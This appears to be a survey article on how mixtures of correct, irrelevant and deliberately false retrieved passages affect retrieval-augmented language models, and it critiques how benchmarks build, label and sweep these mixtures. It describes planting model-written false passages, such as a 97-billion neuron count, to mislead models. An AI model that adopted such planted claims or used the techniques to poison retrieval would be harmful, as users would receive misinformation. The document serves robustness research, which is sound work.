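# How the Mixture of Correct, Irrelevant and False Passages Affects Retrieval-Augmented Language Models

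## Retrieval-augmented models and the three kinds of passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages fetched from a collection of documents before it answers a question. Without these passages, the model can use only what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so its answers are as old as its training data and users cannot easily check where they came from. To address both problems, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia, whose text people can read, correct and replace.

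The benefit of retrieval depends on whether the passages contain the correct answer, are irrelevant to the question, or are false. Researchers study this effect by building sets of passages with known shares of each kind, changing the shares while keeping the questions fixed, and recording the answers. They want to learn which mixtures lead a model to give the true answer, the false one, or none.

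### From question to answer

The corpus is the whole searchable collection. The context is the handful of passages that reach the model's prompt, the text the model processes before it writes. Lewis and colleagues used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia as their corpus, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. During training, their system fetched five or ten of these chunks for each question.

The retriever scores each passage against the question and keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Some retrievers, such as BM25, score passages mainly by the words they share with the question. A dense retriever compares meanings. It uses a neural network to turn the question q and each passage d into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that texts on similar topics get similar vectors. As Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Power of Noise*, the score is usually the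 dot product s(q, d) = q · d, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

This score measures only how close a passage is to the question. Two passages that differ only in the number of brain cells they report will get nearly the same score, whichever number is right.

The system then passes the selected text to the language model, which writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In one version of the original design, the model processed each passage separately, and the system combined the results:

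p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a passage, and the sum runs over the top k passages. The term p(z | x) comes from the retriever, so a passage with a higher score has more influence on the answer. Many later studies use a simpler arrangement. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) ran an off-the-shelf retriever over Wikipedia and added the retrieved text to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues used a single prompt with an instruction, then all k passages, then the question. Such a prompt has no explicit weights, so each passage's influence depends on how the model processes the whole text. Experiments with mixtures try to measure this influence.

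The instruction also affects which responses the model is allowed to give. Cuconasu and colleagues told their models to extract a short answer from the documents, or to return a fixed code if no document contained one. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, likewise gave their models a set sentence to use when the documents held too little information. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, instead asked the model to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted, and did not mention abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or in conflict. A model may well abstain less often when its prompt does not offer that option, so abstention rates from experiments with differently worded prompts are hard to compare.

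### One question, three passages

Yigit-Sert used the question "How many neurons are there in the human brain?", and the answer counted as correct is about 86 billion. Suppose a retriever returns three passages for this question.

One comes from the review article *The uniqueness of the human brain* and gives an average of 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells. This is a gold passage, meaning that it contains or supports the correct answer. Cuconasu and colleagues use "gold" more narrowly, for the passage that a dataset's makers originally paired with the question, and call any passage that contains the answer "relevant". The wider sense is more useful for judging what a model could have found in its context, because any passage that contains or supports the answer would be enough.

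The next passage describes the brain's lobes and their functions but gives no count of neurons. It is a distractor, a passage that supports no answer to the question. A passage about the rules of tennis would also be a distractor, though a retriever is much less likely to return it. The troublesome distractors are near misses. Cuconasu and colleagues imagine someone who asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse and gets a passage on the colour of Joséphine's. Chen and colleagues pair a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature with a news report about the 2021 prize. For the neuron question, a near miss would be a passage that gives only the count for the cerebral cortex, about 16 billion. The figure is accurate and the wording is close to the question's, so a model could copy the number even though it answers a different question.

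The last passage, which puts the number of neurons at 97 billion, is a false passage (or "misinformation passage"), meaning one that supports a wrong answer. Yigit-Sert had a language model write such passages, and the figure of 97 billion appeared in answers based on them. False passages also occur without anyone planting them. *Basic Neural Units of the Brain* (Zhang, 2019), a tutorial article, gives an average of about 100 billion neurons. According to *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024), this was the accepted estimate until 2009, and writers still quote it widely although no clear study supports it.

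In an experiment, a "false" passage is one that contradicts the reference answer. If the question is who won a Nobel Prize, such a passage is also untrue. If the question asks for an estimate, it may not be, as Goriely's article also shows. The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a study of four male brains. Goriely calculates that with so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 73 to 99 billion, which includes 97 billion. The only other study he could find used five female brains and gave an interval of roughly 61 to 73 billion, which excludes 86 billion. A model's score on such a question is therefore only as sound as the reference answer.

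Other papers use different names for these passages. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) divides "noise" into seven types, including "supportive noise" for passages that are on topic but lack the answer, "semantic noise" for off-topic passages, and "counterfactual noise" for false ones. Chen and colleagues use "noisy" only for documents that are relevant to the question but do not contain the answer. Two studies can therefore report the same "noise ratio" for very different prompts.

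### Parametric knowledge and the two conflicts

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer without any retrieved passage. Lewis and colleagues distinguished parametric memory, stored in the model, from non-parametric memory, stored in the index. They compared their system with "closed-book" models, which had only parametric memory. Yigit-Sert tested for parametric knowledge by switching retrieval off and instructing the model to answer from its own knowledge alone. The model's answer to the neuron question was approximately 86 billion.

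The test's result applies only to the model tested, because a small model may fail a question that a large one answers correctly. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) therefore advise researchers to choose questions that suit the model under test. They also note that a model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded, so a correct answer to one wording is useful evidence of parametric knowledge but does not show that the model would give that answer reliably.

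Retrieval can produce two kinds of conflict, which Xu and colleagues call context-memory conflict and inter-context conflict. In a context-memory conflict, a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, for example when the passage that gives 97 billion is the only one in the prompt and the model would otherwise have answered 86 billion. In an inter-context conflict, one passage contradicts another, as when the prompt contains both the review article and the false passage. Both conflicts can arise in a single prompt. Distractors cause neither, but they take up places in the context. A model that receives only distractors must answer from its parametric knowledge, abstain, or guess.

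The survey attributes both kinds of conflict to the same two causes, outdated information and misinformation. When a passage conflicts with a model's parametric knowledge, the model is often out of date. For example, a model may have learned the old estimate of 100 billion neurons during training and then receive the review article with 86 billion. Here the model should follow the passage, and supplying newer information of this kind is one of the main reasons for using retrieval. Yet this case has the same form as the one with the planted passage, since in both the context contains one number and the model would otherwise have given another.

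Therefore, no fixed preference between retrieved context and parametric knowledge can be right in both cases. A model that always followed its context would correct its own errors when the passages were right, but it would also adopt any errors they contained. If it always kept to its parametric knowledge, planted passages could not affect it, but retrieval would be pointless wherever it already had an answer. Ideally, a model would give each passage as much weight as its support warrants. Retrieval-induced sycophancy occurs when a model gives a passage more weight than this and so drops an answer it would otherwise get right.

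When passages conflict, the model can compare them. It can in principle use their dates, their sources, the quality of their arguments, and the number of passages supporting each answer, though that number is an uncertain guide. If two gold passages support 86 billion and one false passage supports 97 billion, going with the majority gives the correct answer. If one of the gold passages is replaced by another false passage supporting 97 billion, the same policy gives the wrong answer, even though the question, model and instruction are unchanged. This is a good reason to vary the mixture step by step, since testing only clean sets and entirely false sets would miss the point at which the answer changes.

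Such a test has four possible outcomes: the model gives the true answer, gives the planted false answer, gives a wrong answer that nobody planted (such as 16 billion, the figure for the cerebral cortex), or abstains. A score that records only correct and incorrect answers combines the two kinds of wrong answer, although an unplanted one suggests confusion and the planted one probably means that a particular passage influenced the model.

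### Search results and company files

This matters because retrievers do not return only gold passages. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, trace the faults in retrieved text to the corpus, which may hold duplicates, outdated text and misinformation; to the retriever, which favours near misses; and to the assembly of the prompt, where a snippet can lose the date or the condition that made it true. They argue that these faults matter more now because language models increasingly replace people as the readers of search results. A model carrying out a long task may search many times, and one misleading snippet can affect every later step.

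It is unclear how often live search returns false passages. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) collected about nine search results for each of 458 queries and had annotators classify any disagreement among them. The annotators marked 297 of the queries (65%) as conflicting but found misinformation in only 5. The paper attributes the low number to search engines ranking misleading pages lower or blocking them. The queries were carefully chosen, so neither figure is an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

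The 65% also covers different kinds of disagreement. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a similar classification, in which search results may complement each other, express opposing opinions, differ because some are outdated, or differ because some are wrong. Complementary results and opposing opinions do not fit the division into gold and false passages, which applies only to questions with one verifiable answer. Outdated results do fit, because a passage that was correct when it was written but now supports a wrong answer is a false passage, although a count of deliberate or careless misinformation would leave it out.

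Outdated text is a particular problem inside companies. *EvidenT* (2026) notes that most retrievers assume a clean and well-indexed corpus, while company repositories are fragmented and inconsistent. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks which grade of concrete to use for a station. The base contract from 2020 specifies Grade 25, but amendments from 2022 and 2024 changed the terms, and the correct answer is now Grade 40. An ordinary search returns text from all three documents because all three match the question. The paper claims that this practically guarantees a hallucinated or conflicting answer, which is too strong, since a model could compare the dates if the snippets still included them. However, the search must also return the newest document. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on simulated company files, includes questions for which one document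 replaces another. If the retriever finds only the old one, the context contains a false passage, no gold passage, and no second passage to reveal the conflict.

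## How gold, distractor and false passages are made and checked

To vary the mixture, an experimenter needs a stock of gold, distractor and false passages to draw on for each question, because ordinary search results do not come in chosen proportions. The passages also have to be labelled correctly. If a distractor contains the answer, or a gold passage fails to support it, the model receives a different mixture from the one the experimenter reports.

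### Choosing the questions

Most of these collections start from questions with one clear answer. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes single-hop questions, which one passage can answer, from the Natural Questions dataset, and multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, from HotpotQA. It leaves out questions with an unclear reference, such as "How many people are in our country?", and questions with several acceptable answers, such as "Where is Zimbabwe located?". One of the paper's prompts uses nearly the same Zimbabwe question as its worked example, so the second rule was evidently hard to apply.

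A model that already knows an answer may give it regardless of the passages it receives, so Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, RGB, from the latest news. They used ChatGPT to turn each article into an event, a question and an answer, then checked the answers by hand and removed questions whose answers were hard to find through a search engine. This gave 600 base questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Using recent news becomes less effective as newer models are released. A question about the 2022 Nobel Prizes was new to the models of 2023, but a model released in 2026 has very probably seen the answer in training.

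### Gold passages

Some gold passages come from search engines. For each RGB question, Chen and colleagues fetched ten web pages through Google, split them into chunks of at most 300 tokens, and used a dense retriever to keep the 30 chunks closest to the question. They added the search engine's snippets, then sorted the chunks and snippets by whether they contained the answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) collected passages for their dataset RAMDocs in a similar way, using the Brave search engine and chunks of up to 100 words.

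A passage can contain the answer without supporting it. For example, an article about a galaxy with 86 billion stars contains the right number for the question about neurons, though few retrievers would return it. Two subtler cases appear among the examples in *Magic Mushroom*. One question asks who plays the male lead in *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The gold passage, as the paper prints it, names Carey Mulligan as the lead actress and lists Matthias Schoenaerts, the expected answer, among the other performers, but does not say that he is the male lead. Another question asks when Catholic churches were allowed back in England. The gold passage says that the Pope re-established dioceses in 1850, and the reader has to assume that the question means this event.

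Faulty gold labels distort results most when the prompt contains few gold passages. Suppose one gold passage in five does not support the answer, and these faults are independent. With five gold passages in the prompt, the chance that none supports the answer is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. With one gold passage, it is 20%. Part of the drop in accuracy as gold passages become rarer would then come from bad labels, but the experimenter would attribute it to noise in the prompt.

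Zhang and colleagues needed ten gold passages per question, so they had GPT-4 reword the original one. They report that GPT-4 first replaced words that did not matter to the answer with synonyms, each with a probability of 20%, and then changed the sentence structure. For single-hop questions, they prompted GPT-4 to write ten versions that differed from the original by more than 80% in sentence structure and stayed within 15% of its length. GPT-4 could also delete parts of the passage and add new details, as long as the correct answer remained. This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of leaving the meaning unchanged, since an added detail may be false. To catch such changes, the researchers had both a language model and people check the passages.

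Even when the rewordings are accurate, a prompt with seven of these gold passages presents the same evidence seven times. If the original passage does not support the answer, the copies probably do not either. The calculation above assumed independent faults, so it would overstate this dataset's quality. The copies also make it easy to find the correct answer by counting passages, because the gold passages all agree, and independent web pages seldom agree so closely.

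### Distractors and leaked answers

The easiest way to get distractors is to remove the gold passages from the search results and keep the rest. RGB uses chunks that the retriever ranked highly but that do not contain the answer. These tend to be closely related to the question, and they resemble what a real system would give a model.

Zhang and colleagues instead took paragraphs from before and after the gold passage on its Wikipedia page and called them "inconsequential noise". For the question about Catholic churches, one such paragraph says that England remained Catholic until 1534, and in the paper's example the model answered "1534". For distractors unrelated to the question, they drew passages at random from the Wikipedia pages for other questions.

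Language models can write distractors too. For *NOVA*, a study of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write all the unhelpful passages. These passages related to the question in several ways. An "entity-relevant" passage mentions the right things but gives only partial or tangential facts about them, such as the weight of the human brain for the neuron question. A "relation-relevant" passage gives the right kind of fact about something else, such as the number of neurons in an elephant's brain. Writing passages this way gives the experimenter some control over how likely a distractor is to mislead a model, which using passages left over from a search does not.

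The main risk with any distractor is leakage, where the passage contains the answer. Paragraphs next to a gold passage are especially likely to contain it, because articles repeat their main facts. Searching for the answer string misses answers worded differently, such as "eighty-six thousand million", and passages from which the reader can work out the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 check each neighbouring paragraph twice, once for factual accuracy and once for whether it revealed the answer directly or indirectly. They do not report how many paragraphs failed.

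Even a low rate of leakage can have a large effect, because prompts contain many distractors. If each distractor has an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, a prompt made of ten distractors has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one leak. The experimenter would record a prompt with a leak as having no gold passage, but the model would often answer correctly and would seem to withstand noise or to know the answer already. Leakage therefore makes models look more robust at high noise ratios than they are, while unsupported gold passages have the opposite effect.

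Testing each passage on its own can detect both faults. A person, or a strong model told to use only the text, should be able to answer the question from any gold passage but not from any distractor.

### Swapping the answer

The simplest way to make a false passage is to take a true one and replace the answer with something else of the same type. For RGB, Chen and colleagues did this by hand. They asked ChatGPT for questions it could answer from parametric knowledge, such as who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature. They then verified the answers, retrieved documents, and changed the answer wherever it appeared. These 200 questions are separate from RGB's 600 base questions, which are about news and have gold and distractor passages but no false ones.

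Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to make the false passages. Their prompt for single-hop questions has three stages. GPT-4 first finds the entities in the short answer that are relevant to the question and replaces each with a wrong one from the same domain (their examples change relativity to quantum mechanics and 2019 to 2023). It then rewrites the text until more than 85% of the wording differs from the original. Finally, it checks that the new entity fits the places, dates, quantities and technical terms around it. The prompt forbids swaps across categories, conflicting dates within a passage, and violations of common sense, such as fish climbing trees. Details irrelevant to the answer stay unchanged.

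The surrounding text in a swapped passage can reveal the change, a common weakness that these rules address. However, the rules apply only within one passage, and a false passage can also contradict other passages in the prompt. In an example that Wang and colleagues use in their prompts, a false passage changes the basketball player Michael Jordan's birth year from 1963 to 1998. Another passage says that he belonged to a championship-winning college team in 1982. It counts as a distractor because it does not give his birth year, yet it is enough to refute the false passage. Prompts with the same numbers of gold, distractor and false passages can therefore differ considerably in difficulty.

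It also matters whether the false passages for a question agree with one another. The *Magic Mushroom* prompt calls for ten false passages but does not require them to give the same wrong answer. In one of the paper's cases, the model was asked how many *Beverly Hills Cop* films there are and replied "four or five or six or seven", when the expected answer was three. Its false passages presumably gave different numbers. When false passages disagree like this, the gold passages may be the largest group that agrees, even if the false passages outnumber them. The experimenter also cannot measure false-answer adoption in the usual way, because there is no single planted answer to count.

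False passages are harder to make and check for multi-hop questions. For these questions, the *Magic Mushroom* prompt gives GPT-4 only the gold passage, without the question or the answer, and tells it to change the meaning. In the prompt's example, the original sentence says that a radio station plays a mix of Hindi and regional music, and one altered version says that it has stopped playing regional music. If the question were about the city in which the station broadcasts, this change would leave the evidence for the answer intact. Human checkers later asked whether the answer entity had been replaced, which should catch many such failures. But a multi-hop question can also depend on a passage that supplies only an intermediate fact and never mentions the answer, and it is unclear how the check would apply to that passage.

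### Generated and natural falsehoods

A model can also write a false passage from scratch. In NOVA, a "counterfactual" passage contradicts the correct answer and supports another with specific, plausible-sounding information. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro this definition with examples and prompted it to write five varied candidates at a time. They kept only the last three for their main experiments. This method works for any question, even one without a convenient passage to edit, and can produce as many false passages as an experiment needs.

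The typical problem with model-written false passages is their style. If the gold passages come from Wikipedia and a model writes all the false ones, the two groups differ in vocabulary, rhythm, length and apparent certainty, as well as in truth. A model under test may rely more on fluent, direct text than on encyclopaedic text, or may have learned to discount text that looks generated. In either case, the experiment would partly measure the model's response to style. None of these papers reports how large this effect is in its own data.

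The way passages are made can reduce this problem. *Magic Mushroom* used GPT-4 to rewrite both the gold and the false passages, so the two should sound alike, although the neighbouring and unrelated paragraphs remain ordinary Wikipedia text. Wang and colleagues changed only the answer inside a retrieved document, which preserves the original author's style. Training a simple classifier to guess a passage's label without seeing the question or the other passages would test for the problem directly. If the classifier did much better than chance, something other than the evidence would be revealing the labels.

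Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, object to all manufactured falsehoods. They argue that such passages lack the subtlety of real misinformation, which works through framing, omission and bias and rarely contains an outright falsehood. Their example of a poor test comes from an earlier dataset of documents edited to contain wrong answers. One edit changes the worldwide takings of the film *Titanic* from 2.187 billion to a different number. They point out that a person would probably be misled too, because nothing in the passage reveals the change.

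This objection is strong against experiments where the false passage is the only one in the prompt. A model that repeats a wrong number from its only source may have given the best answer possible without outside knowledge. The objection is weaker when the prompt also contains gold passages, or when the model can already answer correctly without the passages, because the model can then compare the number with other information. Manufactured passages also have an advantage over natural ones, because the experimenter knows exactly which false answer each one supports.

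### The forty-one documents of Magic Mushroom

*Magic Mushroom* combines most of these methods. It contains 7,468 single-hop and 3,925 multi-hop questions, each with 41 documents, which is enough to fill a ten-document prompt with many different mixes of document types. The documents have five labels between them, which do not match the terms used here.

| Label in *Magic Mushroom* | Documents per question | How Zhang and colleagues made them | Kind of passage in the terms used here |
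|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 10 | GPT-4 reworded the original gold passage | Gold |
| Distracting | 10 | GPT-4 replaced the answer in the gold passage and reworded it | False |
| Low quality | 7 | GPT-4 introduced errors into related text; other documents are thin or badly formatted | Distractor or false |
| Inconsequential | 7 | They took paragraphs near the gold passage and had GPT-4 check them | Distractor |
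| Irrelevant | 7 | They drew passages from the pages of other questions | Distractor |

Readers are most likely to misunderstand the label "distracting". Documents with this label support a wrong answer, so they are false passages, and this benchmark's results on "distracting noise" are about misinformation.

The "low quality" label is harder to match to one type of passage, because the instructions differ between the two sets of questions. For single-hop questions, GPT-4 had to put errors into passages on the topic without adding a sentence that directly answered the question. In the prompt's example, the question is about the capital of France, and one altered passage says the country has the most World Heritage Sites, when the original said it had the fourth most. That passage is inaccurate but supports no answer, so it is a distractor. For multi-hop questions, GPT-4 had to change the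 correct information in the gold passage itself, which can easily produce a false passage. GPT-4 did not always follow the single-hop rule. For the question about *Far from the Madding Crowd*, a "low quality" document says that Tom Hardy was offered the role of Gabriel Oak and that the casting became official, and the model answered "Tom Hardy".

The benchmark's main experiments draw noise documents at random from this stock. Ten of the 31 noise documents for each question are "distracting", so about 32% of the noise is false. If all seven "low quality" documents for a multi-hop question are also false, the share rises to about 55%. A "50% noise" prompt therefore mixes irrelevant and false passages, and the number of false ones varies from question to question.

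Zhang and colleagues report that two members of a team of five undergraduate and graduate researchers independently reviewed each golden, "distracting" and "low quality" document, and only documents that both accepted stayed in the dataset. For golden documents, the reviewers checked whether the text was complete and kept the original meaning. For "distracting" documents, they mainly checked whether the answer had been replaced. For "low quality" documents, they checked whether important entities had changed and the sentences were still intact. This last check cannot separate false passages from distractors, because changing an entity may or may not create a wrong answer to the question.

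The three categories total 27 documents per question, or about 308,000 in the finished dataset. If the team read each one twice, as described, that took more than 600,000 readings, or about 123,000 per member, not counting rejected documents. The paper describes the team's reliability as high but doesn't report a rate of agreement or the share of documents that failed. It would be wise for users of the dataset to inspect a sample themselves.

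GPT-4 wrote the gold and false passages, screened the neighbouring paragraphs for leaks, and later graded the tested models' answers, so if it misreads a question, it may repeat the mistake at every stage. The researchers compared its grades with human grades on 200 answers at each noise ratio and found them similar, but this comparison does not cover the passages. They also keep a private test set of 1,074 single-hop and 560 multi-hop questions to prevent later models from learning the answers in training.

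### RAMDocs and questions with several right answers

RAMDocs is an exception to the rule that a question should have one answer. Its 500 questions come from AmbigDocs, a dataset about different people or things that share a name. The correct answer to "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor at Berkeley, so two gold passages can give different answers. A passage is false only if it gives the wrong year for the person it describes, such as 1956 for the basketball player.

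For each question, Wang and colleagues chose one to three valid answers and gave each one to three supporting documents. They added up to two false passages and up to two that are irrelevant or of low quality. These numbers vary at random between questions. To make a false passage, they retrieved another document and replaced the correct answer in it with a wrong one, a technique adapted from Longpre and colleagues (2021). On average, a question has 2.20 valid answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 support a wrong one, and 1.08 support none.

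RAMDocs is a fairly mild mixture on average, with about 69% gold documents, 20% distractors and 11% false documents. Many questions can have no false passage, so misinformation does not necessarily explain a low score on the dataset. A model can also fail by leaving out one of the valid answers. The dataset lists an average of 0.86 wrong answers per question but only 0.61 documents that support one, so some of the listed wrong answers seem to have no supporting document.

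Wang and colleagues describe no check of the finished passages, and some could be mislabelled because RAMDocs keeps only some of the valid answers to its ambiguous questions. If AmbigDocs lists four people with the same name and RAMDocs keeps two, a passage labelled irrelevant may contain a valid answer about a third. A year substituted to make a passage false could also match one of the omitted answers. It is unknown how common such cases are, but searching the added passages for the omitted answers would find the obvious ones.

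### RAGuard and labels based on a model's mistakes

To obtain natural misinformation, Zeng and colleagues built RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. They reduced PolitiFact's six-point scale to true and false and left out the intermediate ratings. For each claim, GPT-4 generated search terms, and a Google search restricted to Reddit returned up to ten posts. This produced 16,331 documents, an average of 6.2 per claim.

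Zeng and colleagues did not plant anything in these posts, so they needed a way to identify the misleading ones. They gave GPT-4 each claim with one document and asked it for a verdict. They labelled the document "supporting" if the verdict agreed with PolitiFact's, "misleading" if it disagreed, and "unrelated" if GPT-4 considered the document irrelevant to the claim. This produced 2,685 supporting documents (16.4%), 1,812 misleading ones (11.1%) and 11,834 unrelated ones (72.5%).

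The labels thus record how one model responded to a document, which can differ from what the document supports. One of the paper's "misleading" documents is about the time when COVID began, while the claim is about 2010. The document may be accurate, but it supports no answer about 2010, so in this report's terms it would be a near-miss distractor. Zeng and colleagues define "misleading" relative to language models and say that people can usually resolve these cases easily.

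The definition risks circularity, because the documents used to test whether models make mistakes were labelled "misleading" when a model made mistakes with them. As the paper describes it, the procedure also does not compare GPT-4's verdict with the one it would have given without the document. If GPT-4 was wrong about a claim for other reasons, a document that had no influence would still be labelled "misleading", unless GPT-4 set it aside as unrelated. This could well happen, because GPT-4o, a related model, judged only 67% of the claims correctly without documents. The "misleading" set is therefore likely to contain unusually many hard claims, on which other models would also do badly without any Reddit documents.

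Zeng and colleagues offer several replies. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash label part of the dataset again and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the supporting and misleading labels, kappa was 0.789 for Claude and 0.650 for Gemini. If these documents had the same balance of labels as the whole dataset, these values would correspond to agreement on roughly 90% and 83% of them. The figures do not cover the "unrelated" label, which applies to almost three quarters of the corpus. They also show only that models tend to make errors on the same items, which would happen if the claims were hard.

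Another reply is that GPT-4o held up best of the eight models when given only misleading documents, even though GPT-4 had produced the labels. This is decent evidence that the labels do not merely capture quirks of the GPT-4 family, but it does not address the problem of hard claims. A small human study is more relevant to that problem. Four people judged 64 claims with and without documents. The two with little political knowledge did better with the documents, while language models did worse. So the documents were of some use to readers who could weigh them, though four people are too few to settle how misleading the documents are.

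A fairer measure of the documents' effect would compare each model's accuracy on the 788 claims that have at least one misleading document, with and without such a document. RAGuard's test of ordinary retrieval from the whole corpus avoids this problem because it scores every answer against PolitiFact's verdict and does not use the labels.

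## How the ratio is defined and a sweep is run

Once every question has a stock of labelled passages, the experimenter decides how many of each kind to put in the prompt. Let g, d and m be the shares of gold, distractor and false passages in the context, so that g + d + m = 1. Three ratios can describe the mixture:

noise ratio = d + m

misinformation ratio = m

false share of answer-bearing passages = m / (g + m)

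The noise ratio is the share of passages that are not gold, and the misinformation ratio is the share that are false. The false share of answer-bearing passages is the proportion of false passages among those that support any answer. It excludes distractors, so it is undefined when every passage is a distractor.

Suppose the prompt for the question about neurons contains 3 gold passages, 4 distractors and 3 false passages. The noise ratio is 0.7, the misinformation ratio is 0.3, and the false share is 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5. The table compares this mixture with four others of the same size.

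| Gold | Distractors | False | Noise ratio | Misinformation ratio | False share of answer-bearing passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With ten passages, a noise ratio of 0.7 can mean anywhere from zero to seven false passages. In the top row, nothing in the prompt contradicts 86 billion, while in the third row, false passages outnumber gold ones by more than two to one. This difference affects scores. Zhang and colleagues built two scenarios with 30% gold documents each, and Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 75.2 out of 100 on one and 46.8 on the other.

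The misinformation ratio alone does not determine the mixture either. If three of ten passages are false, the other seven can all be gold or all be distractors. The false share has the same problem, because it is 0.5 for five gold and five false passages and also for one gold passage, one false passage and eight distractors. The noise ratio and the misinformation ratio together determine the proportions of gold, distractor and false passages, but reporting the three counts is simpler.

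### Sixty-six mixtures and one path

If a prompt of ten passages contains G gold ones, it can contain from 0 to 10 − G false ones, which allows 11 − G mixtures. Summing over G from 0 to 10 gives 66 mixtures. For k passages the total is (k + 1)(k + 2) / 2, or 21 mixtures for five passages and 10 for three. The mixtures can be plotted as a triangle of points, with all gold, all distractors and all false at the corners.

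A ratio sweep repeats the same questions at several of these points, usually along one path. Chen and colleagues put five documents in each prompt and replaced gold documents with distractors, at noise ratios from 0 to 0.8. Their sweep covers five of the 21 mixtures, all on the edge between gold and distractors. They tested the distractor-only corner separately, since the right response there is to abstain. Yigit-Sert followed the edge between gold and false passages, with three passages per prompt and four mixtures, and called the resulting accuracy plot a Poison Ratio Curve.

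Zhang and colleagues drew their noise documents at random, so prompts with the same noise ratio contain different mixtures of documents. At a ratio of 0.5, if every noise document is equally likely to enter the prompt, about 12% of prompts contain none of the documents labelled "distracting" and about 18% contain three or more. The average over these prompts is a useful estimate for mixed noise, but it does not show how much the result depends on the false passages.

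Two sweeps along different edges can give very different curves for the same model, and both can be correct. A claim that a model "breaks down at 50% noise" therefore holds only for the path tested.

### Replacing passages or adding them

An experimenter can raise the noise ratio by replacing gold passages or by adding passages to those already there. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses replacement. It starts from k retrieved passages and uses GPT-4o-mini to write a corrupted version of each, with at least one checkable error and as few edits as possible. The mixed condition keeps the total at k and draws half the passages from the corrupted versions. Topic, style and length therefore stay much the same as the misinformation ratio goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1.

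Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteDRAG*, a study of question answering over long documents, appended noise instead. If a method retrieved K units of content, they added ⌊ρK⌋ irrelevant units, where ρ is their noise ratio and the brackets mean rounding down. For K = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this adds 5 passages to 10, and only a third of the final 15 are added noise. In general the added share is

ρ / (1 + ρ)

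so half the context would be added noise only at ρ = 1, and the study stopped at 0.5. Rounding down also weakens the test for methods that retrieve little. With three retrieved pages, ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add nothing, so the curve must be flat up to that point whatever the method.

Dong, Lin and Ding (2026) also appended noise in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*. They added random documents to the top five search results, but defined the noise ratio as the added documents' share of the final set. A 50% ratio means five added documents, which would be a ratio of 1 in *RouteDRAG*. A 70% ratio requires eleven or twelve, which more than triples the context length.

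Neither definition equals the noise ratio defined above, because the original search results also contain distractors. If 4 of the 10 passages in the *RouteDRAG* example are gold, adding the noise raises the true noise ratio from 0.6 to 11/15, or about 0.73, while the stated ratio rises from 0 to 0.5.

Appending is usually the milder test, because every gold passage stays in the prompt. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the answering model, *RouteDRAG*'s accuracy on the DocBench questions was 75.86% without added noise and 73.9% at the highest ratio. This small drop should not be compared directly with a result from a prompt that has lost half its gold passages. Replacement is closer to a system that can fit only a small, fixed number of passages in its prompt, so each bad passage keeps a good one out. Appending tests the effect of retrieving more text than the system needs.

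The same paper also tests adding unrelated pages to the source document before indexing. This changes the ratio in the corpus but not necessarily in the context, because the retriever may return none of the added pages.

### What else changes along the path

In a sweep that mixes only gold and false passages, each step replaces a gold passage with a false one. If accuracy falls, the model may have followed the false passage or may have lacked the evidence that was removed. Repeating the sweep with distractors instead of false passages separates these explanations. A prompt with 3 gold and 7 false passages lacks the same evidence as one with 3 gold passages and 7 distractors, so the difference between their scores is the effect of the falsehoods. A more direct control keeps the gold passages fixed and replaces distractors with false passages one at a time, which holds the noise ratio constant.

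The count of gold passages may be wrong because a passage not labelled gold can support the same fact as one that is. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), which examined long documents that state the same fact on several pages, found this in 47 of 196 questions (24%) in the 15-candidate inputs of an existing benchmark, MM-DocRAG. If a 15-passage prompt has one labelled gold passage and one unlabelled passage that supports the same fact, the reported noise ratio is 0.93 and the true ratio is 0.87. The difference is small, but the model has twice as many gold passages as the experimenter thinks.

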